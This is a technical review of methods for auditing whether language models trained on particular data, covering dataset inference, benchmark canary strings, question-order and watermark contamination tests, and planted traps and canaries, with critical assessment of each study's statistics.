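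Dataset inference can give a false positive even when the suspect and held-out sets are split at random. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled 1,400 posts by a single blogger, fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them, and divided the rest into a suspect set and a held-out set. The model had seen neither set, but the 2024 method still flagged the suspect set as training data. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages from each post and below 0.001 with ten or more.

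Zhao and colleagues blame small differences in content between the posts. But they had shuffled the posts, so those differences arose by chance, and a valid test should allow for chance. The t-test probably failed because it assumes that passages are independent, while passages from one post share a topic and tend to have similar scores. If scores within a post have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 passages taken 25 to a post carry about as much information as 300 independent ones. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 1% would then have an actual rate of about 10%. The rate could be higher still if passages from the same post end up in both A and B, because the regression can learn a post's topic in one part and detect it in the other.

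### Testing whole documents

In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) deal with this dependence by making the document the unit of the test. They cut each document into chunks and give each chunk a p-value by comparing it with chunks from documents that the developer did not use. They then convert each p-value p to cot(πp) and average the results to get the document's score. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0 and a p-value of 0.01 becomes about 32, so a few chunks with very small p-values can noticeably raise the score of a long document.

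The test measures how far the scores of the suspect documents differ from those of the held-out documents. It then shuffles whole documents between the two groups many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large. If the developer used none of the documents and the two groups are exchangeable, the false positive rate cannot exceed the chosen threshold. Similarity between passages of the same document doesn't affect this limit, because the shuffling keeps those passages together.

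They tried this on scientific papers from the Pile and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. At a threshold of 5%, the test flagged about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100 when half of the papers in each collection were training data. Identifying which individual papers the model had trained on was much harder. The method found fewer than one in ten of them when the expected share of false accusations was limited to 10%. Fine-tuning data was easier to detect. Under the same conditions, the method identified about 75% of the medical question-and-answer records that a model had seen in two passes of fine-tuning.

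The guarantee still depends on the held-out documents. Niu and colleagues prove that if the scores depart from exchangeability by δ (the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event), the false positive rate can rise by up to δ. An auditor cannot measure δ directly. When Niu and colleagues filled the medical comparison set with unusually long answers, the share of false accusations exceeded the 10% limit in collections with few training records. Their collection test also reacts to any difference between the groups, even if the suspect documents look less familiar, so a poor match can trigger it in more ways than it can trigger the t-test. The method also needs some documents that the auditor knows are in the training data. Getting these may require the developer's cooperation, although Niu and colleagues suggest that old Wikipedia articles could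 work.

### Generating the held-out set

Zhao and colleagues propose generating the held-out set. They cut the owner's documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and fine-tune a language model on some of them. They then give the model the beginning of each remaining passage and have it write a new ending. The real endings form the suspect set and the generated endings form the held-out set. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the documents worked badly, since a small classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.52 for the generated endings.

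A small difference between the real and generated endings can still produce a false alarm, so the method trains two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the scores improve the separation, the model was presumably trained on the real endings. Without this correction, the method gave p-values below 0.001 both for data the model had trained on and for data it had not.

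With the correction, the blogger's training posts had a p-value of 0.01 and the unseen posts 0.13. On 16 subsets of the Pile, every training set had a p-value below the threshold of 0.05 and no unseen set did. Four of the unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, despite a statement in the paper's text that all were above 0.1. Those four would have been false alarms at the 2024 method's threshold of 0.1.

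The correction assumes that the text-only classifier detects every difference between generated and real text. That classifier is a tiny network, and it may miss differences that affect a large language model's scores. The method also doesn't correct for the effect of publication, since other websites may quote the real endings but can't quote the generated ones.

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested both methods on datasets about the size of a benchmark. With 2,000 texts per set from four subsets of the Pile, the 2024 method was right in 28 of 32 cases and missed training data in the other four. The synthetic method was right in only 12 of 32, fewer than the 16 it would have got by always answering no. The generator had too little text to learn from, and a text-only classifier could spot its endings with an AUC of about 0.8 to 0.9. With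 a generator trained on nearly all of each subset, the method was right in 23 of 32 cases and gave no false alarms. Synthetic data is therefore little help to the owner of a small collection.

The 2024 method did worse when the held-out set was less well matched. Zarzecki and colleagues tested three sizes of OLMo 2 on the training splits of three benchmarks, using each benchmark's own test split as the held-out set. The method correctly flagged GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the models had trained on. It also flagged MMLU and DROP at all three sizes, although by their account OLMo 2 had not trained on either. The two splits of a benchmark can differ in difficulty or style, and the t-test cannot distinguish the effect of such a difference from the effect of training. On seven medical models, the method made the opposite mistake and missed the training split of one exam dataset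 every time.

The same study includes CoDeC, a method that needs no held-out set. It puts another text from the dataset into the prompt and checks whether the model becomes less confident, which tends to happen when the model already knows the dataset. CoDeC gave nearly the same score to the training and test splits of the same source, so it can suggest that a model knows a type of material but not which texts the developer used. Over all three methods and 25 models, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. (For benchmarks, an auditor can also avoid a held-out set by comparing the published order or wording of the questions with alternatives.)

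### Working from answers alone

All of these methods need token probabilities. In *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a method for question-and-answer fine-tuning datasets that uses only a model's written answers and needs no held-out set. They take five open models that did not train on the dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They keep the questions for which fine-tuning moved every model's answer much closer to the answer in the dataset. Then they put those questions to the suspect model and flag it if, on most of them, its answer is closer to those of the fine-tuned copies than to those of the originals.

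The comparison with the originals matters because a model can give the expected answer without having seen it. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a public dataset and counted how many of its answers nearly matched the dataset's. On 2,136 classification questions, 869 answers nearly matched after fine-tuning, compared with 168 before.

On each of four datasets, the method correctly classified all 20 models trained on the dataset and all 20 innocent models when the innocent models had trained on unrelated data. In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues split each dataset in half, built the reference models from one half and trained the innocent models on the other. The method then wrongly flagged 2 of 20 innocent models for SlimOrca, 3 of 20 for OpenHermes and none for the other two datasets. The researchers report that using more reference models, with more varied designs, reduces these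 errors.

This harder test is realistic because SlimOrca consists of answers from OpenAI's GPT models, and a developer may well have trained on other answers from the same models. A false positive rate of 10% or 15% would be far too high to support an accusation, and 20 models are too few to measure a low rate. The method doesn't produce a p-value, so an auditor can judge its reliability only from trials like these. It also stops working if the developer trains on less than half of the dataset.

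### Image generators

CDI (Copyrighted Data Identification; Dubiński et al., 2025) extends dataset inference from text to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Its membership scores measure how well the model predicts the noise that an auditor has added to an image, since it tends to do this better for images it trained on. The remaining steps, including the comparison with a held-out set, are the same as for text.

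Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate what share of a collection the developer used, with generated images serving as the held-out set. The generator must be a different type of model from the suspect model, because diffusion models denoise each other's images unusually easily. They also compress and reconstruct the owner's images with the generator's software, so both sets carry the same artefacts. On one large image generator, their estimates were off by about six percentage points on average. They did not test collections that the developer had not used at all, so these results don't show how large a share the method would attribute to an innocent developer.

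## Canary strings and other marks on benchmarks

Dataset inference is hard to use on benchmarks because they are small and seldom come with a well-matched held-out set. But benchmark makers can mark their questions before releasing them. The most common mark is a canary string, a fixed unique string that the maker puts in every benchmark file. The best-known one comes from BIG-bench, a large 2022 collection of test tasks for language models.

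Developers can search their training data for a canary string and drop every document that contains it, without knowing anything about the benchmark. The string can also be evidence that a model trained on such documents. The BIG-bench string is a long run of hexadecimal characters that no model could guess, so a model that reproduces it without looking it up almost certainly trained on text containing it. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many later benchmarks built their own strings around the BIG-bench one, so that developers who filtered for the original would remove those benchmarks too. The BIG-bench string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation.

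### Which models reproduce it

In 2024, a forum user asked Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, for the BIG-bench canary string. The user first tried Meta's own chat site, but the model ran a web search, so its answer was useless as evidence. The user then moved to a site for comparing models, hoping that the models there had no tools. The user asked what a canary string was, then whether the model knew of the BIG-bench one, and finally suggested that it might know the value and asked it to try. The model then gave the correct string. In an earlier test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given it after two prompts.

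The same user also tried GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. When the prompt spelled the benchmark's name "BIG-BENCH", the model produced a short, made-up hexadecimal string. With the correct spelling, "BIG-bench", it produced the correct string most of the time.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that have reproduced the string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5. The last two are from late 2025. The post doesn't give the prompts or say whether the models could search the web. The string is easy to find online, so the list is weaker evidence than the Llama test.

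### What reproduction shows

If a model gives the correct canary string without searching, the string was in its training data, but the test questions may not have been. The model could have learned the string from a blog post, a forum thread about canary strings, or another benchmark that includes it. It could also have trained on a benchmark file that contains questions but no answers.

A model that fails to give the string may still have trained on the files. GPT-4o mini would have seemed unable to give the string if the user had stopped at the wrong spelling. A model can also train on a string too few times to recite it, and a developer could delete the string from a file but keep the questions.

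Benchmark makers can reduce this ambiguity by deciding in advance what counts as reproduction. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, has such a rule. The maintainer searches a model's output for an exact copy of the string, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces, and then for near copies, which differ by a few single-character edits. The string has 28 characters, but 22 of them are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that guessed this part and got the other six characters wrong would still match 79% of the string, so a safe threshold for near copies has to be higher than that.

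*AgentFairBench* puts the same canary string in its public repository and on every item of an unpublished set. If a model reproduces the string and its developer never had access to the repository, *AgentFairBench* treats this as a sign that the unpublished set leaked. But it would be hard to establish that the developer never had access, since anyone can copy a public repository. A separate string for the unpublished items would make it much easier to tell a leak from exposure to the public repository.

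### Filtering by string or by question

The reports about Gemini 3 Pro started an argument about whether developers should filter by canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Google has chosen to remove benchmark text by other methods instead. The post argues that these methods are weaker and lists three kinds of material they could miss: benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude, models' worked answers to test questions in blog posts that carry the string, and ornithologists' discussion of a benchmark question about hummingbirds.

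A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google filters for the benchmark questions themselves, which is stronger than filtering for the string. This should catch the worked answers and the hummingbird discussion whether or not the string is there. The commenter would still have preferred to use both methods. The model review *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* infers from the model's knowledge of the string that Google doesn't filter for it aggressively enough, but notes that the string can appear on other posts.

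The hummingbird example favours Google's approach, since ornithologists are unlikely to add a canary string to their conversation. The string is most useful for benchmarks that the developer has never heard of, because matching questions requires a copy of them. Filtering by string also removes some harmless pages that merely mention it, but they must be a tiny share of the web.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses both methods. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published with the model, Anthropic describes three filters. The first removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. The second, for longer test items, removes documents that share more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark. The third removes documents, or groups of associated documents, that contain the BIG-bench string or a similar one from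 the Alignment Research Center.

Yet Opus 4.5 reproduces the BIG-bench string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* concludes that no one can tell from Anthropic's public statements how this happened. Anthropic does say that some test documents got past its filters because of differences in formatting, and a string split over two lines might get past them in the same way.

The content filters also missed some benchmark material. One problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Opus 4.5 made a small mistake and arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but it wrote the correct answer, 237. When Anthropic investigated, it found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data, despite targeted efforts to remove them. Anthropic now asks people to attach canary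 strings to public benchmarks and to models' answers to them. This would help with new material, but the AIME solutions already online have no canary string.

### Testing the order of the questions

Benchmark users want to know whether a model trained on the test items, and a canary string gives no error rate for that question. Tests that prompt for the items themselves have a similar problem. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes a method in which the auditor gives a model the name of a benchmark and the beginning of an item, then looks for an exact or close copy of the rest. As with other extraction attempts, a match on a short question proves little.

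*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a contamination test whose error rate can be calculated. A benchmark file lists its questions in a fixed order, which is usually arbitrary. A model that trained on the file may have learned this order and so assign it a higher probability than a shuffled one, which there is no reason to expect from a model that never trained on the file.

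In the simplest version, the auditor computes the probability of the whole file in its published order and in 100 random orders, then ranks the published order among them. This is the rank test for planted numbers, applied to orders. The p-value can't go below 1/101, and a much lower limit would take far too much computing. Oren and colleagues therefore also developed a faster version:

1. Cut the file into consecutive pieces, for example 50 pieces of 20 questions.
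2. Compute the log-probability of each piece in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the piece many times and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the figure for the published order.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the 50 differences are above zero on average.

To try out the test, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They added ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 questions to the training data, including each set between one and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of 2 in 100 billion or lower. It missed all three that appeared once, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. In another experiment with fewer copies, it began to detect some sets at two copies and became fairly reliable at about four.

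The false positive rate holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If the questions have running numbers, or related questions stand next to each other, any model may assign the published order a higher probability, even if it never trained on the benchmark. As a control, Oren and colleagues ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical text, and got no significant results on seven of their eight benchmarks. On the eighth, MMLU, they had to discard 14 of the 57 exams because the test flagged them on BioMedLM or GPT-2, neither of which could have trained on them.

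They then audited four open models. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. They report 38 p-values, counting the control, and dividing a 5% threshold by 38 gives 0.0013, so this result is borderline, and they advise caution about it. On the remaining MMLU exams, Llama 2 and Mistral had p-values of 0.014 and 0.011, which they treat as only suggestive because they had chosen the exams by a rule of thumb.

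*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks with a threshold of 0.001. The test flagged benchmarks including XQuAD, a set of reading questions, for the instruction-tuned 7B versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. XQuAD has several questions about each passage, so if the file keeps them together, a model might favor that order without having trained on the file. But the test didn't flag Gemma's base model, which should also have favored an order that keeps related questions together. This makes contamination during later training more plausible, though one unflagged model is weak evidence.

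A benchmark maker can remove the doubt by shuffling the questions before release and saying so publicly, as Oren and colleagues recommend. The order is then a randomly chosen tracer. The test still detects only copies that keep this order, so it fails if a developer shuffles the questions or a crawler collects them one by one from different pages. It also misses contamination through a benchmark's sources, such as the Wikipedia articles that a set of reading questions is based on.

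### Publishing one of several wordings

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) puts the mark in the wording of each question, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. A language model rewords every question several times, each time using a watermark with a different secret key, which nudges the model towards different words. The benchmark maker publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private.

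After a suspect model comes out, the auditor measures the model's perplexity on the public wording of each question and subtracts its average perplexity on the private wordings. The auditor caps the most extreme differences, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the public wordings have lower perplexity on average. Comparing versions of the same question controls for some questions being harder to predict than others.

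An earlier test, PaCoST, compared the original questions with reworded ones. That comparison is unsound because language models tend to prefer text written by language models. On four of five datasets, a simple classifier based on word counts distinguished the originals from the rewordings with an AUC above 0.8. The same classifier did no better than chance at telling apart rewordings with different keys.

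Rastogi and colleagues continued the training of Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens, including one copy of the public version of four benchmarks. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data. The p-values were:

| Benchmark | STAMP | STAMP without watermarks | STAMP without pairing | Dataset inference with unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.00012 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.00028 | 0.0051 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
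| MMLU | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | 0.0000066 | 0.0014 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

STAMP detected all four benchmarks after a single exposure. The order test had failed after a single exposure, but it was run on a different model and different data. The watermark lowered the p-values by a factor of 18 to 212, somewhat less than the "at least two orders of magnitude" that the paper reports. About 600 questions were enough for a p-value near 0.001. The signal weakened as the training data grew, but hardly changed between four and six billion tokens. This is only mildly reassuring, because large commercial models train on trillions of tokens.

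The maker chose one public version for each whole benchmark in a single random draw. With five private versions, a rank test based on that draw alone could not give a p-value below 1/6. The t-test can give smaller p-values because it also assumes that a model not trained on the benchmark has no general bias toward the words that the public key favours. This assumption is plausible because the favoured words change with the preceding text.

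Rastogi and colleagues also checked the test for false positives in two ways. On a Pythia model that had not trained on the marked data, the p-values for the four benchmarks and two other collections ranged from 0.21 to 0.55. On the contaminated models, they tested unseen items from the same six sources, marked with the same public keys, and got p-values between 0.07 and 0.73. A benchmark maker who wants a stronger guarantee can randomly choose the public version of each question separately, so that the test relies on hundreds of random draws instead of one.

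Rewording can damage a benchmark if it changes what a question asks. In this case, no score moved by more than 3.1 percentage points across five models and four benchmarks, and the models' ranking stayed the same. An earlier kind of mark, which replaced letters with lookalike characters, cut one model's TriviaQA score from 52.7% to 23.6%.

STAMP can't help with benchmarks that are already public, and like the order test it needs token probabilities. (A related method also has a watermarking model reword the questions, but looks for the watermark's word preferences in the suspect model's predictions.)

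### What contamination means for a score

A positive test is a reason to distrust a comparison between models, but it doesn't show how much contamination changed the scores. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence for exposure, and it depends heavily on the number of questions. STAMP's p-value for GSM8K was about a hundred times lower than for MMLU, but this doesn't mean that contamination raised the GSM8K score more. Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single copy of a benchmark barely affected the score, yet STAMP can detect a single copy. Conversely, the order test is unlikely to detect the reworded questions and loose solutions that led Opus 4.5 to give an AIME answer it had not worked out.

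To estimate how much memorisation affects a model's score, testers have to compare it with the score on questions the model can't have memorised. Anthropic tried several ways of doing this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026. Most of the question-and-answer pairs in CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, were in the model's training data. Anthropic rewrote 100 items so that the correct answers changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview scored higher on the new items than on the originals, and so did models from Google and OpenAI. Large-scale memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the original score, but if the rewritten items were slightly easier, they could hide a small effect.

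Equivalent problems are harder to write for SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems. Anthropic had a Claude model estimate how likely each solution was to be memorised, then recalculated the scores without the problems flagged as suspicious. At the reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three versions of the benchmark and reduced the new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. With all problems included, the lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points.

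BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% without tools or extended reasoning. The model deduced some of the unaided answers, so Anthropic looked only at the short ones. Of these, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorisation. Anthropic left the score for MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with pictures, out of the system card because it found many of the pictures in the training data and couldn't write enough equivalent questions.

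Keeping a benchmark's questions secret avoids much of this work. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, with partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The questions stay in an encrypted environment, so they can't leak into the training of later models. A secret benchmark can still overlap with training data if its makers drew the questions from public exams or papers.

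## Random strings and invented facts planted in documents

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced exposure, a measure of how strongly a model has memorised a planted string. Google was training Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence, on the emails of millions of users, and a suggestion might reveal something private that one user had written. To gauge this risk, the researchers planted random phrases in the training data.

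Exposure uses the same ranking as the rank test, with the most probable candidate first:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted item)

Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. The planted number ranked first in probability among the billion possible nine-digit numbers. Its exposure, which is log₂ of the number of possibilities minus log₂ of its rank, was therefore 29.9, the highest possible value. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been 19.9. The runner-up, 281265117, differs by one digit and was about 15 times less probable.

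For an item drawn at random, the p-value of the rank test is p = 2^(−exposure). An exposure of 1 means p = 1/2, which is typical of a number the model has never seen. A p-value of 1% corresponds to an exposure of about 6.6.

Users may never see a planted string even if its exposure is high. After "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, although the planted number begins with 2. In the test of Smart Compose, a phrase planted 10,000 times among about a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for anyone to extract it. That is reassuring for privacy, but an exposure of 10 also corresponds to a p-value of about one in 1,000, so the phrase would have made a good tracer.

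### Repetition, length and rarity

Mapmakers have sometimes added a fictitious street to catch rivals who copied their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, did something similar with 7,500 public-domain books. Each book got its own trap, in most cases a passage that a language model had written, repeated at random places in the text. The books went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters and three trillion tokens of training text. For books without traps, two leading membership tests had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52, hardly better than guessing. For the traps, the best score was the model's loss divided by another model's loss, and it gave these AUCs:

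| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Each figure is based on 500 planted and 500 unused passages, so chance alone could move it by about 0.04. A 50-token trap left no clear trace even after 100 copies. Even with the best result, 0.748, a test with a 1% false positive rate would detect only about 8% of planted traps, assuming the scores of planted and unused traps follow bell curves of equal width, so an author with one book would usually learn nothing. A publisher with 25 such books could average their scores and get a result almost five standard errors from the value expected by chance.

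Traps were easier to detect when their text was less predictable, as measured with a different model. Among the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to about 0.8 for the least predictable. The most detectable traps were much odder than anything in an ordinary book.

Wei and colleagues found strong traces from far fewer copies in BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They tested hashes from Stack Exchange that were already in its training data. A hash is a random-looking string of hexadecimal characters computed from a file. They compared the model's loss on these hashes with its loss on random strings of the same length, and could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than 90 times, with a false positive rate below 5%. One 128-character hash occurred only 12 times, yet its loss was more than ten standard deviations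 below the average for random strings. Hashes of 32 characters were that easy to detect only if they occurred more than 100 times. This was a natural experiment on one model and at most 150 hashes, so the threshold of 90 occurrences is a rough guide.

BLOOM is more than 100 times larger than CroissantLLM and was trained on far less text, which probably explains much of the difference. The placement of the copies may matter too. Two long hashes occurred many times but left weak traces, and Wei and colleagues found that most of those occurrences were in the same document. Meeus and colleagues put all the copies of a trap into one book. A book of average length with 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap fills about 100 of the 2,048-token sequences that CroissantLLM trained on, so each sequence held about ten copies. An owner may therefore do better to spread the copies over many documents.

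Controlled experiments on small models support most of this. When Wei and colleagues appended one random string to more and more documents, the trace grew quickly at first but grew little beyond about 200 documents, because the loss on the string can't fall below zero. A longer string still helped after that, because averaging over more characters makes the losses on unused strings less variable, so the planted one stands out more. Adding other training data weakened the trace in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly affected it in one with 410 million.

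How strongly a model memorises a planted phrase also depends heavily on the training recipe, which an outside data owner doesn't know. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly the same accuracy with different settings, and one memorised the same planted phrase much more strongly than the other. With one of the recipes, nine copies were enough for the researchers to extract the phrase.

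### Look-alike letters

An owner can also mark the existing text instead of adding to it. Wei and colleagues listed 28 letters that look identical to another character in Unicode, the standard set of computer characters. For example, a Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a", but a language model splits a word that contains it into different and much rarer tokens. In the simple version, the owner flips a coin for each of the 28 letters and, if it lands heads, replaces that letter everywhere, which gives about 268 million possible patterns. In a stronger version, the owner flips separate coins for every distinct word. With 256 marked documents, the stronger version was about as detectable as a random string of 20 characters.

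Marks made with look-alike letters interfere with one another when several owners use them, because the training data then contains most of the possible spellings of each common word. The model's loss then also falls on patterns that a given owner didn't use, so that owner's own pattern stands out less. Random strings don't have this problem, because there are so many possible strings that a few extra ones in the data change nothing. Look-alike letters are also easy to remove, since a developer can convert them all back with a lookup table.

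### What filters remove

Repetition makes a planted text easier to detect, but developers routinely delete repeated text because duplicates waste computation and can make a model worse. Many remove near-identical documents, which doesn't affect a trap inside a long book. Some also delete any passage of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere in the data, as happened with the public datasets RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400. That would remove the extra copies of a 100-token trap, and the table above shows that a single copy leaves little trace.

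Filters that remove strange text pose a similar problem. Meeus and colleagues report that the filters developers used at the time didn't affect their traps. But a stricter filter would first remove the least predictable traps, which are the easiest to detect in a trained model.

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tried to get around deduplication by making every copy of a trap slightly different. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each with ten copies of a 100-token trap. Exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. With four tokens changed in each copy, the AUC was 0.87, and with 32 changed it was still 0.68. When the four changes were evenly spaced, the longest passage that any two copies shared averaged 41 tokens, too short for the 50-token rule, a common deduplication filter. The AUC was then 0.86, only 0.04 lower than with exact copies.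 The experiment covered only fine-tuning, where traces are stronger than in pretraining, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who looks for traps could still remove them.

Cui and colleagues simulated such a developer. They planted three kinds of tracer in ten million tokens of web text: a random ten-character string, an identical 100-token passage, and differently worded documents about their invented dessert, Heritage Pie. Removing exact duplicates deleted about half of the identical passages and nothing else. They then built a filter that measures how often each short run of tokens occurs and how predictable it is. The random strings and identical passages stood out. The documents about the pie looked like the rest of the data, and the filter couldn't have removed them without discarding a lot of ordinary text.

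This filter tests for unusual wording, which the varied documents avoid. A developer could also look for an unfamiliar name that occurs in many documents from one website, and that search might find Heritage Pie. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces some words with rarer synonyms instead of adding text, so there is no invented name or repeated passage to find.

### How strongly models learn an invented fact

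Cui and colleagues got the strongest traces by planting the same document about the pie repeatedly. Paraphrases left weaker traces, and the weakest came from documents in different styles, such as news articles and forum threads. The gap narrowed as the number of documents grew. In models with 160 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, they needed about 256 documents for a reliably significant result. If only their share of the data mattered, a corpus of a trillion tokens would need more than two million documents. The BLOOM hashes suggest that large models need far fewer, but Cui and colleagues did not pretrain a large model to test this.

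In their test on a seven-billion-parameter model, the 1,000 documents made up about 0.5% of a short extra round of pretraining, a much larger share than most owners could hope for. The loss on the planted facts was 5.4 standard deviations below the average for alternatives such as "Heritage Pie is from France". The gap was still 4.6 standard deviations after fine-tuning on a set of trivia questions, though commercial models go through much heavier post-training.

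The model's 76.5% accuracy in answering questions about the pie is far above chance. For each of the pie's four attributes, a language model had listed about 50 plausible values, and the researchers drew one at random. A model that had never trained on the documents and named one value per answer would be right at most 2% of the time on average. Cui and colleagues put their result 15.8 standard deviations above chance, but converting that figure to a p-value using a normal distribution would overstate the evidence. They asked each question 100 times but drew only four random values, with 50⁴ possible combinations, so the p-value cannot be lower than about one in six million, which is still more than enough for most disputes.

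### A simulated comparison of five canaries

*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) compares five kinds of canary: a rare English word, an invented technical phrase, an unusual word order, a distinctive claim about the document's subject, and an identifier in code comments. Their AUCs range from 0.875 to 0.903, but their detection rates are only 51% to 60% at a false positive rate of 5%. The AUC can be high despite these modest rates because it covers every possible threshold, including lax ones that would flag many innocent developers. At a false positive rate of 1%, Weinberg's scores imply a detection rate of about 30%.

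However, Weinberg trained no language models. All 36,000 trials are random draws from bell curves, whose means Weinberg set in advance from earlier research on memorisation. The assumed advantage ranges from 0.0065 for the word-order canary to 0.0110 for the invented phrase, while the score for a single query has a standard deviation of 0.155. The simulated detection rates rank the five canaries in the same order as these assumptions, so the comparison is no evidence that one kind works better than another.

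The simulation also guarantees the correct false positive rate, because it draws the scores for canaries and control texts from the same bell curve when a model was not trained on the canaries. A real model might give a rare word a lower probability than its control text for reasons unrelated to training. The claim that canaries remain detectable after complete paraphrasing, with an AUC of 0.864, has the same weakness, since no one paraphrased any text.

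The simulation can support a calculation of sample size. In a typical case, the total assumed shift is less than half a standard deviation, and the test detects it about half the time with 30 queries. With 120 independent queries, the test would detect it about 95% of the time. One of the headline figures looks wrong even under the simulation's own assumptions. Weinberg gives a detection rate of 73% at a 1% false positive rate for large models with the most canaries, but the average score in that condition is 2.35 and the threshold is 2.33, so the detection rate should be about 50%.

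### Canaries that are easier to detect

Experiments on real models show that the choice of canary affects how often it is detected. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on conversations with canaries added. Each canary was an ordinary passage followed by a short secret, usually a single token. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, a randomly chosen token gave a detection rate of 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate. Using one of the rarest tokens in the data raised the detection rate to 15.0%, and using a pair of tokens that seldom occur together raised it to 19.2%. A new token that the developer adds to the model's vocabulary for this purpose raised it to 49.6%.

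On Llama 3.2 1B, however, the new token reached only 28.2%, compared with 44.2% for a random token. Only the developer can use a new token, since an outside owner can't change a model's vocabulary. Owners can use rare words and unlikely pairs, but in pretraining a model learns to predict the whole text, while in these fine-tuning runs it learned to predict only the secret. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained to predict the whole text, the rates fell to 0.8% for a random token, 10.0% for an unlikely pair and 13.2% for a new token.

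Developers also plant canaries in their own training data to estimate how much private information a model might reveal. Panda and colleagues argue that the commonly used random canaries lead developers to underestimate this risk, because people trying to extract training data target what the model memorised best.

### Canaries change how strongly other canaries are memorised

A further complication is that adding other canaries to the training data can raise a canary's exposure. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (October 2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on records that each linked a context, such as a customer's name and query, to a random code, then measured the exposure of the codes. For a model that reads screenshots, they kept a group of canaries fixed, including their codes and positions in the training run, and added other canaries with more copies.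 The median exposure of canaries that appeared once rose from 4.11 to 6.99, which corresponds to a drop in p-value from about 6% to 0.8%.

The effect was larger in a text model with 20 billion parameters. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the others did too. Their median exposure was 13.29 when they appeared alongside canaries with more copies, which means the correct code ranked first out of 10,000. The canaries with more copies may have taught the model that names go with codes, making each new pair easier to learn, but the experiments don't establish the cause.

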